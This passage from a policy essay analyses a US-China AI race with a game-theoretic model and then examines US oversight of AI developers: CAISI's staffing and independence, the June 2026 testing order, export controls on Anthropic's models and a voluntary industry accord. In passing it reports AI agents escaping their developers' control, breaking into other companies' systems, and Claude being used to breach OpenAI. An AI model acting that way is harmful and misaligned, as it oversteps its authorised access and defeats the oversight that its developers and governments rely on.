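| One fast, one careful | 9.2% | 81 for the fast one, 9.8 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 10% | 45 each |

Each side does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 81 instead of 49 against a careful rival, and 45 instead of 9.8 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 45, although each would get 49 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find the same structure in the case for racing, then argue that this case overstates the benefits of winning and ignores how one country's racing provokes the other.

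Suppose that a catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by a further *C*, whoever caused it. Against a careful rival, a side can expect 49 − 0.02*C* if it is careful and 81 − 0.092*C* if it rushes, so being careful is better once *C* passes about 444. Against a rival that rushes, it can expect 9.8 − 0.092*C* if it is careful and 45 − 0.1*C* if it rushes, so rushing is better until *C* reaches 4,400.

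Between those two values, each side does best by copying the other. If *C* is 1,000, two careful developers average 29 each, and if one of them switched to going fast, it would fall to −11. Two fast developers average −55 each, and if only one of them became careful, it would fall to −82.2. Both would much rather be careful together, but neither can safely go first without good reason to think the other will follow, which is why trust and verification matter so much. Above 4,400, each side should be careful whatever the other does.

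Fudenberg and Koh found the same pattern in a much more elaborate model of two companies, which they think might also apply to America and China. Both companies race when the danger is low, racing is no longer stable when it is high, and either outcome can last in between. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's calculation, so both race however terrible it would be. The worked example comes close to this when the rival is already fast, because if one side is careful, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 10% to 9.2%.

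Gan also finds that restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a rule that applies to all of them. In the main scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a rule that slows every developer cuts it to 4.1%. A rule that requires every developer to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, but doesn't limit speed, cuts it only to 53.6%. The 75% is an assumption, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

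These models assume that both players believe in the danger. Someone who isn't worried about catastrophe will go fast even against a perfectly trustworthy rival, so no inspection scheme would change his mind. Trump's disbelief in the danger therefore seems to matter more than his distrust of China.

### How far ahead is America?

Trump's estimate of a one-year American lead is hard to check, because companies often keep their most capable systems private. Fudenberg and Koh include this gap between private and released systems in their model. A comparison of released models would understate the lead if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, and overstate it if they hold back less. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* assumes a similar lead, of a year "or two at the most", but only for the sake of argument.

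Theft could quickly erase the US lead, whatever its size. Hashim and colleagues report that security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in September and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. Chinese spies could presumably try the same, so if US labs race ahead with poor security, China may get their research too.

How far America can slow down and still finish first depends on the size of its lead. In Gan's scenario, a developer that halves the share of its computing power that goes to capability research finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is that short because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing. If China were a year behind, America could make that cut and still finish almost eight months ahead. If China were three months behind, America would finish about a month after it. The case for speed is therefore stronger if America's lead is shorter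 than Trump thinks.

Trump draws the opposite conclusion. Explaining why he didn't want to cooperate much with China, he said "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A leader does give up more than a follower if both stop. But *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which, when teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity toward the others, up to total safety. A comfortable lead therefore lets a developer be careful without losing.

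The worked example supports the same conclusion. A careful win succeeds 98% of the time and a fast one 90%. Even if a catastrophe counts as no worse than losing the race, a developer does better by being careful as long as this removes less than about 8% of its chance of winning. Being careful removes 80% of that chance for a developer facing an equally matched, fast rival, but it might remove very little for a developer far ahead.

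### Is China running the same race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that zero-sum talk about China is central to the administration's rhetoric, but that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". According to the paper, China's strategy prioritizes long-term development, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. If so, America could slow down without losing a race to AGI, because no other country would be competing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, likewise thinks American developers face the strongest pressure from each other.

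Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, opposed AI safety regulation, arguing that the greatest risk was Chinese "global dominance". This argument could be correct even though it serves the industry's interests. The article draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hashim and others, so the two are not independent sources of criticism.

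Even if they are right about China's present aims, those aims could change. China's government may want its own advanced models once it sees what the best American ones can do, and American policy could encourage this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A president who announces that the loser gets nothing also gives China a strong reason to try harder.

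### Talks, trust and domestic rules

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, after a two-year halt in official talks on AI safety. The two governments agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Xi said that the technology must develop under human control (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). His statement commits China to nothing, but it goes further than Trump's position. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

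The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid on their own, Washington could explain before Beijing took it for an attack. The channel doesn't slow either country down or let either one check what the other is building.

Supporters of the race can reasonably reply to critics who want America to slow down anyway that, without verification, a less careful developer might take the lead. In the worked example, if only one developer becomes careful, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%, while the chance of catastrophe hardly changes. If America were that developer, China would probably end up with the most powerful AI. Some advocates of regulation accept part of this argument. Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, says in GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026) that stronger rules are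 urgent but that the race makes slowing down harder.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who want a pause want a mutual one. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a pact could work without trust if it included shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman argues that restraint makes sense for one side only if it is confident that the other is also constrained.

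A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country's rise, according to Thorbecke. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently second, and wants Washington to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The threat might work, but it would also confirm China's suspicion that the United States is trying to contain it.

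Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, argues that America must regulate AI at home before it can persuade China to cooperate. One practical reason to agree is that a president cannot credibly promise that American developers will slow down if no law lets him slow them. He also cannot offer China proof of what developers are doing if they don't have to tell him. Yet Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accept that neither country is ready to slow down, and think the two countries have plenty to discuss in the meantime.

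Many safety rules don't require a slowdown. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) concludes that America can regulate AI alone. He compares AI with air pollution, which America cleans up without waiting for China because Americans get the benefit. The comparison works best for dangers that begin in America, such as an American model that helps someone make a weapon. It works less well for loss of control, since a Chinese system could escape too. Astral Codex Ten guesses that outside audits and checks on the location of chips would add "maybe another 1%" to the burden of existing proposals. An increase several times larger would still use up little of even a three-month lead.

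American voters seem willing to give up more than that. In polling that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% favoured slowing AI down for safety, even if that let China take the lead. The question's wording implied that slowing down would certainly make AI safe, which probably raised the number, but it also included the loss to China that Trump warns about. Few of these voters will base their vote on AI, which ranked 22nd among the issues that mattered most to voters.

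## Whether the government can still oversee AI developers

A government's oversight capacity is its ability to check that AI companies follow safety rules. This requires skilled staff with enough independence to report bad news, access to the models, and the legal power to act on what the staff find. Since January 2025, the American government has lost staff and independence but gained some access to models. In June 2026, it pulled two leading models off the market.

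### Staff

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month NIST prepared to dismiss 497 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easy to fire. Because the institute was so new, the plan threatened much of its staff. NIST dismissed about 70 people in early March, so critics who cite the figure of 497 are describing a plan that the government mostly dropped.

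The institute survived as CAISI and went on testing models, but it has had trouble keeping a director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that a new director started in April 2026 and was out within days. The next resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also run the centre. Mythos alarmed the Treasury and the banks that same April, so the government's main AI testers lost their director when officials most wanted their advice.

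The centre also gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

The cuts went deeper at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had roughly 3,300 employees when Trump took office and lost about a third of them. The administration proposed further cuts, but CISA later announced a plan to hire more than 300 people, which would replace just over a quarter of those who left.

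Trump's June 2026 order then gave CISA more to do. Within 30 days it had to issue new directives on defending civilian agencies' networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relied on existing funds, which left it unclear who would pay for some of this work.

The order did expand one federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. Rosen and O'Brien welcomed this on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*. But O'Brien warned that hiring and security clearances move "at the speed of bureaucracy", and wanted a reserve of experts with clearances the government could call on in an emergency. He also wanted the government to recruit people who understand biological threats and loss of control.

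### Access to the models

CAISI's access to models grew under Trump. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST their major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May 2026. All these agreements are voluntary.

The June order created a second route and put other agencies in charge of it. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has four steps:

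1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
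4. The government helps choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run out before the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait much longer. But "up to 30 days" could also mean two days. Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day limit, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, noted that outside testers who work with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they get.

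The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had more experience testing frontier models than any other part of government. It requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, but only as one of several bodies, and BGR found that the May draft lacked even this requirement. CAISI still kept a role in practice, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes it as part of the administration's framework for testing models before release.

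In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) judged that the order set up the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service listed ways dangerous models could go undetected: a developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the definition of covered models would be the hardest part to get right.

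Even if developers cooperated fully, the order would not cover some dangers. It would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen, and it might not apply to a model that a company never intended to release. O'Brien pointed out that developers use their most capable models internally first, often for a long time, and may never release some of them, keeping them to speed up their own research. If loss of control begins with a model doing AI research inside a company, a review tied to release could come too late.

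The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported no change by early November.

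Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark, since publishing a hacking test would help hackers and let developers train their models to pass it. It is harder to defend for the framework, which presumably covers matters such as who submits what, and when. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that developers might also learn little about how officials had evaluated their models and would have limited ability to challenge the result.

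### The power to stop a model

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version open to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). Export controls usually keep sensitive goods from leaving the country, but giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. An AI company can't easily check every customer's citizenship, which is probably why Anthropic responded to a ban on foreigners by withdrawing both models from everyone. The models became available again on 1 July.

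On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

Adam Conner lays out this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and later returned to the subject in Lawfare. He argues that the voluntary programme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. The foundation had praised Trump's AI Action Plan the year before, so partisan dislike can't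 explain its view.

They are right that the government was deciding when leading models could come out, but Anthropic and OpenAI faced something closer to a veto than a licensing system. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, and applicants who meet them can expect a licence and can appeal if they don't get one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after release. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

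The government's reasons for acting are also unclear. Transformer's writer suspected that officials were more interested in punishing Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration over military uses of Claude, than worried about the model. Conner also takes the feud seriously but concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. Publishing the reasons would help settle the question. Conner also imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats the same status. Nobody has reported anything like this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the framework is secret.

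The June action showed that the government can pull a model off the market very quickly, which is useful in an emergency. But export controls are poorly suited to routine oversight, such as making a company run a safety test, report an accident or let inspectors see what its agents are doing internally. After several AI agents had escaped their developers' control, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate serious cases.

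Trump probably couldn't create a formal approval system on his own even if he wanted one. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing unless the administration found authority for it in existing law or Congress passed a new law. Conner wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided they disclose the decision and courts can review it. That would keep the useful part of what happened in June and make it harder to abuse.

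### How independent are the testers?

The administration renamed CAISI twice, and the changes show what it wanted from the centre. The first, in June 2025, removed the word "safety". By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name followed Trump's instruction to stop writing "AI", and it put "innovation" before "standards". The centre's work continued after the first change, so the new reporting lines matter more than the names.

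Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

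The Associated Press reported much the same on 8 November, citing two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but these include current officials who had no obvious reason to make the White House look bad, so the new reporting line seems well established. Critics also fear that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, but no example of that has come to light.

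The fear is still reasonable. If a tester found that a new model could escape its developer's control, the report would now go to the staff of a president who called that danger a hoax and said on 29 September that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. The centre was never fully protected, because Lutnick also answers to Trump. But the Commerce Department used to stand between the testers and the people who decide AI policy, and an informal reporting line leaves little record of who asked for what.

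ABC News reports that some people think moving the centre closer to Trump might bring it more prominence and money. The centre is small and has no permanent head, which makes it easy to ignore. Those benefits would justify the move if the centre also published its results, but it has stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

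### The September accord

The one-page accord of 29 September 2026 leaves much of the checking to the companies. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's testing in May, did not sign.

According to the Associated Press, the accord contains four voluntary steps. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to judge whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the internal and external auditors' reports. The fourth seems to be the internal monitoring team that appears in a later timetable. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalties. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

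Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In October he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. Clayton also chairs the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science council to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last two areas go beyond the June order.

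On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

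The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is the right problem to start with, because AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer.

Oddly, however, the auditors arrive a month before the deadline for the standards they are meant to audit against. The board committees could meet on the day of that deadline, so their first review of compliance can hardly draw on a finished audit. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for completing their work. And since the standards are "internal", a company can presumably make its audit easier by setting weak ones.

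Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia pointed to the recent hacking incidents and said the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal blamed the race for developers' unsafe decisions and complained that the American people bear the consequences. The headline of Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes a harsher critic.

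Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs. Narayanan noted that companies also innovate in making models safer, and that heavy rules might slow that work too. This is a good argument for letting developers choose their own safety methods, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether anyone outside the company learns the results.

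The best defence is that the accord allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Voluntary practice can show lawmakers what works, and companies that already pay for audits have less reason to fight a law requiring them. Illinois has already passed one. But the accord's sentence doesn't commit Trump to anything, and on the day of the signing he promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development. Amodei, who signed, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

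### Have the security agencies taken over?

Supporters can reply that oversight has moved to agencies better suited to it. The NSA employs expert hackers, knows how to handle secrets, and has far more money than a $10 million centre in the Commerce Department. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president also told the NSA's AI Security Center, the Pentagon and other departments to help companies protect their data centres and models. Rosen called the classified tests and closer cooperation with industry "important steps toward a more systematic approach".

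The reply is mostly right about hacking. The government probably understands new models' hacking abilities better than it did in January 2025. CISA is the exception, because it has lost a third of its staff and now shares responsibility for the new system. The reply is much weaker on biological weapons and loss of control, because the June order didn't tell the NSA to test for either. The science council's report may recommend such tests, but so far the task force has only asked for the report.

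The security agencies also want to use the models they assess. The June memorandum calls for the most advanced ones to be "broadly available to national security professionals". An agency that finds a model very good at breaking into networks might see it as a danger, a useful weapon or both. Clayton's job has a similar tension. Trump told him to coordinate the effort to keep America ahead in AI, and he also chairs the group that checks whether the leading companies keep their safety promises. Outside testers could provide a second opinion, but the June order gave them no role. Bearman wants qualified outsiders to have access, partly because government testers may not keep up with the number of new models.

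The main loss is to the public. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. CAISI's agreements with developers never guaranteed such openness, and the reports under Biden's order also went to officials rather than the public. But the centre used to publish some of its evaluations, and now it doesn't. The NSA's threshold is classified, the framework is unpublished, and the accord sends the auditors' reports to company boards. California's law still lets people read what a company says it will do, but they have much less chance of finding out whether the company did it. When a frontier model comes out now, an ordinary reader usually can't tell whether the government found nothing wrong, found a problem that the company fixed, or never tested it.
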